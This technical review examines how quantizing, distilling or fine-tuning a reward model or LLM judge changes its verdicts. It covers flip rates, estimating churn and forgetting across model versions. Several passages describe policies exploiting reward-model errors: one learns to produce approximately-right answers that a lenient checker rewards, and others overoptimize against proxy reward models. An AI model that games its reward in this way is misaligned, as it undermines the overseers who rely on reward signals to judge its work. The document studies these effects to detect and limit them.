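Quantization no longer had a clear effect on any of the four smaller Skywork models when Shewale and colleagues tested a stronger adversary, which they had expected to do more damage. They generated new wrong solutions to 1,540 problems with a 32-billion-weight model and kept the three most attractive for each problem. Their explanation is that many of these solutions already beat the correct one by a wide margin at full precision, so the original model also prefers them, and rounding errors are too small to change the verdict. Quantization mattered most for wrong answers that scored just below the correct one.

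### Why harmful flips usually outnumber helpful ones

Of Qwen3-0.6B's 6,765 comparisons on RewardBench and the persuasive maths solutions, 2,511 had margins within two noise scales of zero, and the original model was right on 82.2% of these. Flips among such close comparisons would mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones, even if rounding didn't push the reward model towards wrong answers. This is a simpler explanation for the imbalance in its flips under INT4.

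| Original verdict | Close pairs | Share that flipped | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,064 | 16.1% | 332 harmful |
| Wrong | 447 | 30.7% | 137 helpful |

Wrong verdicts were almost twice as likely to flip as right ones. But there were 4.6 times as many right verdicts to begin with, so flips from right to wrong were still 2.4 times as common as flips from wrong to right.

If c is the share of close verdicts that were right to begin with, harmful and helpful flips balance when

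0.161 × c = 0.307 × (1 − c),

which gives c = 0.66. At these flip rates, quantization would improve accuracy on any set of close pairs where the original was right less than 66% of the time. The GRM 2B model under NF4 came out slightly ahead in this way. It was right on 68.3% of its 968 close pairs, and flips hit 8.9% of the right verdicts and 21.2% of the wrong ones, which made 59 harmful flips and 65 helpful ones. Its break-even point was about 70%.

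The same quantized copy could therefore do harm on one task and none on another. Flipped verdicts on close calls can lower accuracy much more when the original reward model is usually right on those calls than when it is nearly guessing. The flip rates also vary with the model, the quantizer and the answers, so a team can't use 66% as a general threshold.

### Checking an altered evaluator

A team can estimate churn on its own data by running both versions of the reward model on a few hundred pairs of answers and counting the verdicts that differ. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, estimates from 200 RewardBench pairs were off by about one percentage point on average, and estimates from 500 pairs by 0.73 points.

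These errors are about what random sampling would produce. If a copy's true churn is 4%, a sample of 200 pairs will contain about 8 flips, and the churn estimate will have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish 4% churn from 12%, but not from 3%. With 500 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. If a sample of 200 pairs contains no flips, the true churn could still be as high as about 1.5%.

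The pairs have to resemble the ones the evaluator will judge in use, because a churn rate doesn't carry over to a task with different margins. Predictions based on margins carry over better, even from a small sample. When fitted to 200 RewardBench pairs, they missed the churn on the persuasive maths solutions by about half a point, while the plain rate missed it by 3.6 points. A team that has only the original model's scores on a new task can therefore make a rough forecast, but counting the flipped verdicts is better once the copy has scored the same answers.

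Because flips cluster at small margins, checking close pairs first gives a more precise estimate of churn from the same number of pairs. Suppose a fifth of a team's pairs are close, 15% of those flip and almost none of the others do, so overall churn is 3%. A random sample of 200 pairs estimates churn with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the team instead checks 200 close pairs and multiplies their flip rate by one fifth, the standard error is only 0.5 points. Without the multiplication, the estimate would be 15%, five times the true churn. Generative judges also need a random sample of wide-margin pairs, since some of these judges flip their verdicts on those pairs too.

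If the team can afford some human labels, it can use them on the pairs where the versions differ most. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for comparing different reward models. It puts each model's scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, then picks the pairs of answers for which the gap between the two answers' scores differs most between two models. The study compared ten reward models, using the ten most disputed answer pairs for every two models, and a language model decided which answer was better.

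The method would find the largest changes for people to inspect if it were applied to an original and its copy. It can't estimate churn, because it selects unusual pairs by design. It can also select pairs whose verdict didn't flip. If the original's margin is 0.8 and the copy's is 0.3, the difference is large but the verdict is the same.

To test directly whether the final output of best-of-N has changed, a team can give both versions of the reward model the same candidates and compare the responses they select. In maths or programming, the team can compare final answers or test results and ignore differences in wording. For open-ended writing, people can read both texts wherever the selections differ. Detecting small changes in accuracy requires a large test. With 1,000 problems, the 95% interval for Llama-3.2-1B was 1.8 points wide, and halving that width would take about 4,000 problems.

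### Re-scoring close calls

A system can also use the quantized copy for most of the scoring and a better model when scores are close. Shewale and colleagues tried this with 32 solutions per problem. The INT4 copy of Qwen3-0.6B scored all 32, and the full-precision 8B model then re-scored the top-scoring solution and any others within half a noise scale of it.

The small copy alone picked a correct solution 80.0% of the time, and the 8B model alone 81.8%. Together they reached 81.5%, with the 8B model re-scoring about a quarter of the solutions. Since the 8B model takes about five times as long per solution, the combined system would take roughly half as long as using the 8B model for everything. This estimate is based on measured scoring speeds, and Shewale and colleagues did not time the combined system.

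Re-scoring with the small model's own full-precision version shows how much of the gain comes from undoing quantization. Full precision raised the small model's accuracy from 80.0% to 81.0%, and re-scoring the same quarter of solutions recovered 0.8 points of that increase. But the quantized model with re-scoring still picked a different solution from the full-precision model on about 30% of problems.

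The noise scale was unnecessary for choosing which solutions to re-score. Re-scoring a fixed number of top-ranked solutions was about 0.35 points more accurate for the same amount of re-scoring. The quantized copy may not be worth using either. In these tests, the 0.6B model ran no faster at 4 bits than at 16, so quantizing it saved memory but no time. A team with enough memory could use the 16-bit version for the first pass and have fewer errors to correct.

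### Training a policy against a quantized reward model

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare policies trained against a reward model with policies trained against its quantized copy. Training against a quantized reward model is easy enough to set up. LLaMA-Factory's *Arguments*, a list of settings for a widely used training library, includes one for the number of bits used to quantize the reward model during reinforcement learning.

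*FP8-LM* (2023) compared training from human feedback in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the resulting policies beat an older OpenAI model in 72.05% and 72.42% of comparisons, respectively. But the 8-bit run changed the precision of the whole training process, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's precision. More recent work on 4-bit reinforcement learning, such as *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), quantizes the policy and rewards it for solving tasks correctly.

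The best-of-64 results can't fill this gap. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can be a poor choice for training. Malik and colleagues also found reward models that did well in best-of-N but lagged in reinforcement learning.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards suggest roughly how much reward error a policy can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a run in which the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. The policy's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. Another policy collapsed with 30% reversed. Reversing the rewards for individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole questions, and doing so at a rate of only 10% lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. These rewards mark an answer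 as right or wrong, so the percentages can't be compared directly with a reward model's churn.

The effect of errors on training depends on their pattern as well as their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Consistently rewarding a certain kind of wrong answer was worse. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, the policy learned to produce them. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned a reward, and learning stalled. Some other consistent errors drove the true reward almost to zero.

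Quantization errors look largely random across many different texts, which suggests that they would slow training at worst. But a quantized copy makes almost exactly the same error each time it scores the same text. If it overrates a style of answer that the policy can learn, the policy will earn more reward by using that style. The original reward model has such weaknesses too, so it would take an experiment to show whether the copy adds new ones.

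Shang and colleagues have developed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to training, and a team could adapt these to compare a copy with its original. More simply, the team could periodically score a sample of the policy's latest answers with both the copy and the original during training. If the copy's average score keeps rising after the original's stops, the policy has probably started to exploit errors that quantization introduced.

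## Whether a distilled evaluator keeps its teacher's rankings

A distilled student, unlike a quantized copy, learns from only a sample of its teacher's outputs, so it may reproduce the teacher's rankings well for some kinds of answer and badly for others. It can also have high fidelity but low accuracy, or the reverse, because fidelity is how often it agrees with the teacher, while accuracy is measured against other labels, such as human ones.

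### What the student learns from

The simplest training signal is the teacher's choice on each pair, known as a hard label. *RM-Distiller* describes this as the usual practice: a generative judge picks the better answer, and the student trains on those picks as if people had made them. If m is the student's margin in favour of the answer the teacher picked, then

hard-label loss = −log sigmoid(m).

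A teacher can also supply the probability q that answer a is better than answer b, which is a soft label. With m now the student's margin for a, and p = sigmoid(m) its own probability,

soft-label loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

This loss is lowest when p equals q. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train large reward models on the probabilities that small ones produce.

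A third option is to copy the margin itself. *RM-Distiller* has the teacher grade both answers, takes the difference M between the grades, and trains the student with

margin-regression loss = (m − M)².

A teacher that grades answers on a scale can pass on still more. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, train evaluators of generated images, and their teacher gives a probability to each possible grade. Suppose it gives one image an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 3, and another image an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5. The most likely grade is 4 for both, so a student trained on that grade alone would see a tie. The average grades are 3.8 and 4.2, which puts the second image ahead. Jin and colleagues train the student to match the whole distribution, using the loss

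Σ q(s) log(q(s) / p(s)),

where the sum runs over the grades s, and q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

Students can also learn from the teacher's written reasons, but this may not produce the best verdicts. Jin and colleagues trained one student with 9 billion weights by having it write out its own reasoning while the teacher rated each token. It matched human preferences on 83.1% of pairs and wrote about 750 tokens per grade. Another student of the same size learned only the grade distributions that the teacher reached after reasoning, and it matched human preferences on 88.6% of pairs using one token per grade.

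### What hard labels leave out

Suppose a teacher reward model has a margin of 0.1 on one pair, nearly a tie, and 4 on another, a clear preference. Partway through training, the student has a margin of 1 on both. The table shows how each loss would change the student's margin. Each number is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training changes the margin. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

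| Loss | Near-tie (teacher's margin 0.1) | Clear preference (teacher's margin 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Widen, 0.27 | Widen, 0.27 |
| Soft label | Narrow, 0.21 | Widen, 0.25 |
| Margin regression | Narrow, 1.8 | Widen, 6 |

Both pairs get the same hard label. The loss keeps falling as the student's margin grows, so the student can't learn from it that the teacher scored one answer only slightly higher in the first pair. The other two losses train the student to match the teacher's margins of 0.1 and 4.

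Hard labels can carry some of this information if the teacher samples its verdicts. Le and colleagues point out that when a teacher picks a with probability q, the average hard-label loss equals the soft-label loss. A student could therefore learn the teacher's uncertainty from many similar pairs. If the teacher always gave its most likely verdict, its labels would not show that uncertainty, however many pairs it labelled.

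Soft labels and margin regression have the same target here but weight errors differently. If the teacher's margin is 4 and the student's is 6, their probabilities are 98.2% and 99.8%, so soft labels barely correct the student. Margin regression gives a loss of 4, even though both models clearly prefer the same response. If the teacher's margin is 0.1 and the student's is −0.1, the verdict has flipped, but the regression loss is only 0.04. A student can therefore match the teacher's margins closely on average and still flip many near-ties.

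*RM-Distiller* replaced hard labels with margin regression when training a student with 3 billion weights. The student's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.3% to 72.7% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and from 71.8% to 75.7% with the 14-billion-weight Qwen3. These figures don't show whether the student also agreed with its teacher more often.

### Why students disagree with their teachers

A small student may lack the capacity to reproduce its teacher's verdicts. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained generative judges of three sizes on 100,000 of GPT-4's gradings. The judges agreed with the test labels on 83.7% of pairs at 7 billion parameters, 85.9% at 13 billion and 90.1% at 33 billion. The smallest judge reached only 75.9% when trained on 3,500 gradings, so the amount of training data mattered too. The test labels came from GPT-4, but Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated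 them to fit human preferences, so the percentages reflect agreement with both GPT-4 and human judgement.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), whose experiments include image classifiers, found that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student is large enough to match them perfectly, so limited capacity does not fully explain the differences.

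The student's base model and inputs also matter. The student in *RoboAlign-R1* grades videos of robots from eight frames each and has 98 million weights, compared with the teacher's 8 billion. Its scores correlated with the teacher's at 0.79 when it used an older type of image network, 0.84 with a newer one whose weights stayed fixed, and 0.88 when training could adjust the newer network's last few layers. A student may also inherit preferences from its base model.

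Some disagreement comes from noise in the teacher's labels. Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, the teacher gives its usual verdict 90% of the time. Two runs of the teacher then agree on only 82% of these pairs, while a student that always gives the usual verdict agrees with any one run on 90%. A test against one set of labels would still show 10% churn for this student, even though it matches the teacher more often than a second run of the teacher would. A sampled teacher therefore needs the same rerun baseline as any other sampling judge.

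To teach the student to ignore the order of the answers, Zhu and colleagues showed it training pairs in both orders and swapped GPT-4's grades to match. The largest student gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. When GPT-4's verdict changes with the order, a consistent student has to disagree with it in at least one order.

### Better than the teacher, but different

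A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still disagree with it often. Suppose the teacher is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and the student corrects 12 of the teacher's 20 mistakes but makes 7 new ones. The student is right on 85 pairs and disagrees with the teacher on 19.

This can happen because random mistakes are hard to learn. If a teacher mislabels one in ten similar pairs at random, the student mostly learns what the other nine have in common. But a systematic mistake, such as always preferring the longer answer, gives the student a simple rule to copy, so a student with high fidelity to its teacher inherits the bias.

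*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* reports that a student with the same architecture as its teacher failed to match the teacher's predictions, and was more accurate on new data as a result. When the teacher was a group of large networks and much more accurate than the student, students that matched it more closely were also more accurate.

For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how well students performed and how closely they matched their teachers. It measured the match by comparing the wording and meaning of written answers, so the finding may not apply to an evaluator's verdicts. Still, it is another reason not to infer how closely a student matches its teacher from how well it performs, or the reverse.

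As before, churn is at least the gap between the teacher's and student's accuracies, and at most the sum of their error rates. These limits are useful here because many studies of distilled evaluators report only accuracy.

### JudgeLM and the limits of fine-tuned judges

JudgeLM was an early success for distilled judges. On a separate test with human labels, Zhu and colleagues' largest student matched the labels on 75.2% of pairs, while a previously published figure for its teacher, GPT-4, was 66.5%. If the two figures are comparable, the student was more accurate than its teacher and disagreed with it on at least 8.7% of the pairs.

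That lead may depend heavily on the version of GPT-4 and its instructions. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran a later version, GPT-4-1106, on the same test. It scored 75.8%, about the same as the student's 75.2%.

Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning had turned such judges into "task-specific classifiers", which do well on data like their training set but lose the general abilities of a language model. They tested this on LLMBar, which has one set of natural pairs and four sets in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is more fluent. On the four deceptive sets, the 7-billion-weight JudgeLM student was right on 23% to 47% of pairs, and GPT-4-1106 on 64% to 77%. GPT-4-1106 was 30 to 51 points more accurate on each of the five sets, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of pairs.

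The students also responded poorly to new instructions. GPT-4 can judge factual accuracy or politeness depending on its prompt, but two of the fine-tuned judges performed about the same whether or not their prompt named the quality to assess. A student trained under one set of criteria can't be expected to match its teacher's rankings when the criteria change.

Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on the JudgeLM data to see whether training data had shaped the judges more than their design had. Two started from the language model Vicuna. One of these wrote its verdict as text, and the other used a classification layer. The third judge started from DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller. The team measured agreement between the judges' verdicts using F1, which here runs from 0 to 100.

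| Compared with | F1 of the three judges |
|---|---|
| Each other | 83–85 |
| The test set's labels, which came from GPT-4 | 68–72 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 64–65 |

The low agreement in the last row is only weak evidence that the students copied their teacher badly, because GPT-4-1106 is probably not the version that produced the labels. The three students' plain accuracy against those labels was 81–82%, and GPT-4-1106's was 84%. On the data from Prometheus, another judge trained on GPT-4's grades, new students' scores correlated with the test labels at 0.83–0.85, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4-1106. So on familiar data, the students matched the labels about as well as a different version of the teacher did, or better.

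The first two rows show that students with different base models agreed with each other more than with the labels they had learned to predict, so their departures from the teacher were largely shared. Label noise that no student can learn could explain this, as could a simple rule that all three students found in the data. Whatever the cause, agreement among several students is poor evidence that any of them agrees with the teacher.

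Huang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They measured how uncertain a student was about each verdict, relative to its base model, and sent the less certain half of the pairs to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four tests was 69.7% for the JudgeLM student alone, 77.5% for the combination and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

### When the answers come from another dataset

Le and colleagues test unfamiliar answers more systematically. They reverse the usual sizes, using teachers of 1 and 1.7 billion weights to train students of 8 billion. This setup, called weak-to-strong training, stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the student to surpass its teacher, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would be a failure.

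Le and colleagues trained each teacher on half of a preference dataset with correct labels, then trained the student on the other half with the teacher's labels. They tested the teacher and student on held-out pairs from that dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, after ordinary soft-label training.

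| Models | Training dataset | Same dataset | Two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | +1.5, +4.8 |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | +2.0, 0.0 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.0, +0.2 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | +1.5 | +2.1, +0.5 |

A student's advantage on the training dataset didn't predict its advantage on other datasets. The main results compare both models with the datasets' labels, not with each other, so they don't show how many of their verdicts differed.

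On new datasets, students trained in the ordinary way fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling. Only about 1.2 of those points came from learning from a weak teacher. The rest remained when students of the same size learned from correct labels, so copying the teacher more faithfully would not have removed it.

Le and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty when training moved the student's hidden states far from those of its base model. With Llama and HelpSteer3, this raised the student's advantage over its teacher on one of the other datasets from 1.5 to 8.2 points. A gap of 8.2 points means that the student and teacher disagreed on at least 8.2% of pairs. The method did not always help. With Qwen and the same training data, the student was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on that dataset.

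### How closely newer students match their teachers

The table lists what the main results of each study reveal about fidelity, with JudgeLM for comparison.

| Study | Teacher and student | Agreement between them | Accuracy or agreement with other labels (teacher, student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4, 33B judge | 89.0% of verdicts, on re-annotated labels | 66.5%, 75.2% |
| *RM-Distiller* | GPT-4o, 3B reward model | Accuracy only | 82.4%, 79.5% |
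| *SAGE* | GPT-o3, 8B judge | Weighted kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.77, 0.73 |
| Jin and colleagues | 27B judge, 9B student | Accuracy only | 89.6%, 88.6% |
| *RoboAlign-R1* | 8B judge, 98M student | Correlation 0.88 | Not compared |
| Le and colleagues | 1B or 1.7B, 8B reward models | Accuracy only | Varies by dataset |

JudgeLM's figure is the closest to a direct count of flips. It implies that the student disagreed with the labels on 11% of pairs, including pairs where either the student's verdict or the label, but not both, was a tie.

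In *RM-Distiller*, the teacher, GPT-4o, and its student often disagree, which their average scores don't show. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, GPT-4o was right on 75.1% of pairs and the student on 87.4%, so they disagreed on at least 12.3%. On Chat Hard, GPT-4o scored 70.7% and the student 51.1%, so they disagreed on at least 19.6%. Because the student did better on Reasoning and worse on Chat Hard, these differences partly cancel in the average, much as harmful and helpful flips do.

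*RM-Distiller* trained the student on 10,000 instructions and changed the training data as well as the loss. The teacher edited bad answers just enough to make them good. In an answer about getting the last item of a Python list, for example, it changed only `L[0]` to `L[-1]`. The two versions no longer differed in length or style, so the student had to learn from the correction. Adding these pairs raised RewardBench accuracy from 72.7% to 76.8%. Also training the student to keep predicting the teacher's text raised it to 79.5%.

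In a second version of the experiment, the answer pairs already had trusted labels, and *RM-Distiller* kept only the pairs where the teacher agreed with the label. The student reached 83.6%, slightly above GPT-4o's 82.4%. This filtering should improve accuracy, but it removes the teacher's known mistakes, so the student learns from a corrected version of the teacher's judgements.

Jin and colleagues' teacher and student image evaluators could disagree on anywhere from 0.9% to 21.8% of pairs, given their overall accuracies. On pairs that people scored more than half a point apart on a five-point scale, they can disagree on at most 3.1%, because the teacher was right on 98.9% of those and the student on 98.0%. Any large disagreement must therefore involve images of similar quality, where quantization also flips most verdicts.

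*SAGE* directly measured how closely its search judge, which LinkedIn trained on 312,000 of the teacher's gradings, matched the teacher. The judge grades each result from 0 to 4. To measure agreement, the paper used weighted kappa, which accounts for how far apart two grades are and is 1 when all grades are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The student and teacher scored 0.81, meaning the average gap between their grades was 19% of the gap chance would produce. The student matched its teacher more closely than the teacher matched human experts (0.77), and nearly as closely as the experts matched each other (0.83).

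Some one-grade differences between student and teacher matter more than others, though kappa counts them all the same. LinkedIn treats grades of 3 and 4 as good matches and suppresses results graded 0 or 1. If the student gives a 3 instead of a 4, the result is still a good match, but if it gives a 1 instead of a 2, the result is suppressed.

LinkedIn then distilled the student again, into a model small enough to rank results while a user waits. This online model had a kappa of 0.767 with the 8B student. It also scored 0.968 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of the list and has a maximum of 1. NDCG can be high even when some results are in the wrong order. For example, if five results deserve grades of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, swapping the third and fourth still gives 0.99. These two figures don't show how well the online model agrees with GPT-o3, since the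 errors from two rounds of distillation can add up or cancel.

If the student's and teacher's scores in *RoboAlign-R1* are jointly normal, their correlation of 0.88 gives a rough estimate that the two would order a random pair of videos differently about 16% of the time (arccos(0.88)/π). That is a larger share of changed verdicts than Shewale and colleagues found in any of their quantized reward models, though the tasks are very different.

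Even this estimate may be too optimistic for videos made from the same instruction. *RoboAlign-R1* also trained a student that was given the instruction but not the video, and its scores still correlated at 0.52 with the teacher's. Some instructions evidently tend to produce better videos than others. A student can get part of its correlation from recognising those instructions, which doesn't help it rank several attempts at the same task. If the full student learned this pattern perfectly, its correlation within a single instruction would be nearer 0.83, and the estimated share of flips would rise to 19%. The within-instruction figure matters most for reinforcement learning here, because the training method compares videos generated from the same instruction.

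### When a policy trains against the student

Choosing answers by the student's score favours those that the student overrates. Suppose the student's and teacher's scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.88. The best of 4 answers by the student's score will average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean on the student's scale and 0.9 on the teacher's. The best of 64 will average about 2.3 and 2.1. Going from 4 answers to 64 more than doubles the gap between the two scores, but the teacher's score still rises.

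A policy trained against a distilled reward model can learn to exploit the student's errors, as it can with any reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model to label training data for smaller ones, then optimized answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, so their early agreement did not last.

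*RoboAlign-R1* regularly retrains the student, as described earlier, to prevent such divergence. When the student was trained only once, the teacher gave the final policy's videos 8.09 out of 10. Regular retraining raised the score to 8.52, and the part for successful manipulation rose from 1.58 to 1.72 out of 2.

This is good evidence that new labels made the student a better proxy for the teacher's preferences. It is less direct evidence about how far the student and teacher drifted apart during training, because the comparison doesn't report that drift, only the teacher's scores for the finished policies. Those scores are also the measure of success, so the refreshed student would pass on any bias in the teacher without lowering the result.

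Jin and colleagues trained an image generator against their student for 10,000 steps, and the student's scores rose on all four qualities it measured. As a final check, annotators compared the new images with the original generator's on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The share who preferred the new images was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the old ones. The student therefore remained useful over 10,000 steps of training, whether or not its teacher would have ranked the images the same way.

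## What fine-tuning on new preferences revises and forgets

Further fine-tuning is meant to change some verdicts, so the number that change can't by itself show whether the update worked. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot should answer questions about medicine doses, which it used to refuse. The new preference pairs favour answers over refusals, and each verdict that flips on such questions is an intended revision. If the reward model also reverses its verdict on which of two sorting programs is better, that change is forgetting, because the new pairs gave no reason for it, although such a flip will occasionally correct an old mistake.

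*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on replacing one classifier with a newer one, uses the term "negative flip rate" for the share of examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The same labels must be correct for both models. After a change in refusal policy, every successful revision would count as a negative flip under the old labels, so a team has to relabel the affected preference pairs or leave them out.

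None of the evaluator studies below reports how many verdicts flipped between versions. Most report accuracy on old data, which only bounds that number.

### Forgetting in a reward model with two features

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as 2 × correctness + 1 × length. Answer a is one unit more correct than answer b and one unit shorter, so a scores higher by a margin of 2 − 1 = 1. If further training raises the length weight to 3, the margin becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and b scores higher. Two answers that differ only by one unit of correctness have a margin of 2 both before and after the training.

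The flip from a to b is a revision if the new data include pairs in which annotators chose a longer answer over a more correct one. The same flip can happen without such pairs. Suppose the two answers in every new pair are equally correct, one is a unit longer, and annotators choose the longer one 95% of the time. The old model already preferred the longer answer, with a probability of sigmoid(1), or 73%, so it only needs to become more confident. Training raises the length weight from 1 to 3, because sigmoid(3) is about 95%, and leaves the correctness weight alone, because the answers don't differ in correctness. The higher length weight then flips the verdict on a and b.

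This forgetting was avoidable. With a correctness weight of 4 and a length weight of 3, the longer of two equally correct answers still wins by 3, and a still beats b by 1. The new pairs fit these weights and the weights 2 and 3 equally well, so training on them does not push the correctness weight up.

A real reward model has billions of weights, and most of them affect many kinds of answer. Its developers can't tell from the weights which old judgements a new batch of preferences will change, so they have to test the model.

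### Meta's production reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models that Meta used to improve its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained four versions in late 2024, each after a new batch of human preferences arrived. The table shows each version's accuracy on pairs of replies to recorded conversations.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
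|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each version did poorly on later batches, and even worse on those where annotators compared a character's replies during a live chat. Accuracy on these was between 50.0% and 54.6%, close to guessing.

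Accuracy on old batches held steady, and Nie and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting. However, each version's training data included every earlier batch, so the December model had also learned from the September preferences. The team describes its preference models as starting from the 70-billion-weight language model Llama 3.1. The results are good evidence that retraining on everything preserves accuracy, but they don't show what would happen if a team updated the September model on December's data alone. Nie and colleagues also credit their annotation guidelines, which they kept nearly constant so that new labels would not contradict old ones.

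Accuracy can stay steady even when many verdicts change. By the limits given earlier, the September and December models could disagree on 1.7% to 53.3% of the September batch. On the December batch, they must disagree on at least 16.7%.

Noisy labels can also hide changes. In a separate experiment, three annotators labelled each pair, and Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Accuracy against the label of one randomly chosen annotator was 59.02% with this training and 59.01% without it, so the training appeared to have no effect. But on pairs with unanimous labels, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%, so at least 4% of the verdicts there had changed.

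### Judges updated on newer answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied updating a judge without replaying old data. They sorted language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard maths problems per attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model and had to pick the correct one. The standard of correctness is fixed in this test, so any verdict that changes from right to wrong is forgetting.

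They first trained three generative judges on the older models' solutions, then trained them further on the newer models' solutions. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. Here the texts were written judgements that reached the right or the wrong verdict. To measure what the update did to old answers, Singh and colleagues used

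backward compatibility = new judge's accuracy on older solutions − old judge's accuracy on older solutions.

The updated versions of Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B had higher backward compatibility than versions trained only on the newer solutions, but the updated Ministral-8B had lower compatibility than its counterpart. Earlier training on old solutions therefore helped two of the three judges assess those solutions later.

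The two successful updates probably caused no net forgetting. Under DPO, judges trained only on newer solutions were more accurate on the older ones than the old judges were, and these two updated judges were more accurate still. For Ministral-8B, the comparison doesn't show whether the update reduced accuracy.

Accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts changed, so higher backward compatibility doesn't imply that the updated judge stayed closer to the old one, although Singh and colleagues interpret it that way.

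Updating the judges also gave them most of the benefit of the new data. Training on newer solutions instead of older ones raised a judge's accuracy on the newer ones by 7.6 points for Mistral-24B and 4.3 points for Ministral-8B. For both models, the updated judge did about as well on newer solutions as the judge trained only on them.

### Uneven forgetting across kinds of preference

The new preferences may concern a different quality from the old ones, such as harmlessness after helpfulness. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested such sequences on Llama-3.1-8B. They used DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The trained language model can still act as one, because DPO implies a score for every answer:

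score = β × log(answer's probability after training / its probability before training),

where β is a fixed constant. Two such scores give a margin and a verdict in the usual way.

Bhandari and colleagues trained on one quality and then another, in both orders, on four datasets. The table shows how accurately the implied scores matched the labels for the quality trained first. Before any training, this accuracy is 50% by definition.

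| Dataset | Trained first, then second | Accuracy on the first quality, before and after the second stage | Mean margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0%, 61.4% | 0.93, 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1%, 55.4% | 0.73, 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, coherent | 86.1%, 80.1% | 4.05, 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, verbose | 66.0%, 57.0% | 0.93, 0.72 |
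| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6%, 95.9% | 14.07, 16.93 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3%, 57.4% | 0.62, 1.23 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honest | 85.1%, 87.8% | 8.20, 15.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, instruction-following | 82.4%, 84.1% | 5.33, 13.11 |

Five of the eight sequences lost accuracy on the first quality, by 5.6 to 10.7 points, and none fell back to 50%. The UltraFeedback results improved because its two qualities overlap. Training on instruction-following alone had already brought accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

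In HH-RLHF, the helpful and harmless sets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pair whose label was reversed between them. Training on harmlessness alone still lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 50% to 38.1%. The two sets favour opposite tendencies, much as the length preferences did in the two-feature example.

The mean margin can be as misleading as accuracy. For helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean margin doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. This can happen if the margin grows a lot on a few pairs and falls below zero on many others. For example, if three margins of 1 become 5, −0.5 and −0.5, the mean rises to 1.33 but two of the three judgements reverse.

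Bhandari and colleagues also tracked the margin on individual pairs, using the language model's average log-probability per token. In HH-RLHF, after harmlessness training, the margin grew on only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs, and the quarter of pairs with the widest initial margins lost the most. In UltraFeedback, the widest quarter gained the most. We would expect both patterns if training shrank or stretched the whole scale, which flips no verdicts, so the size of these changes is weak evidence of how many verdicts flipped. The patterns differ from the noise model of quantization, in which the size of the error doesn't depend on the original margin.

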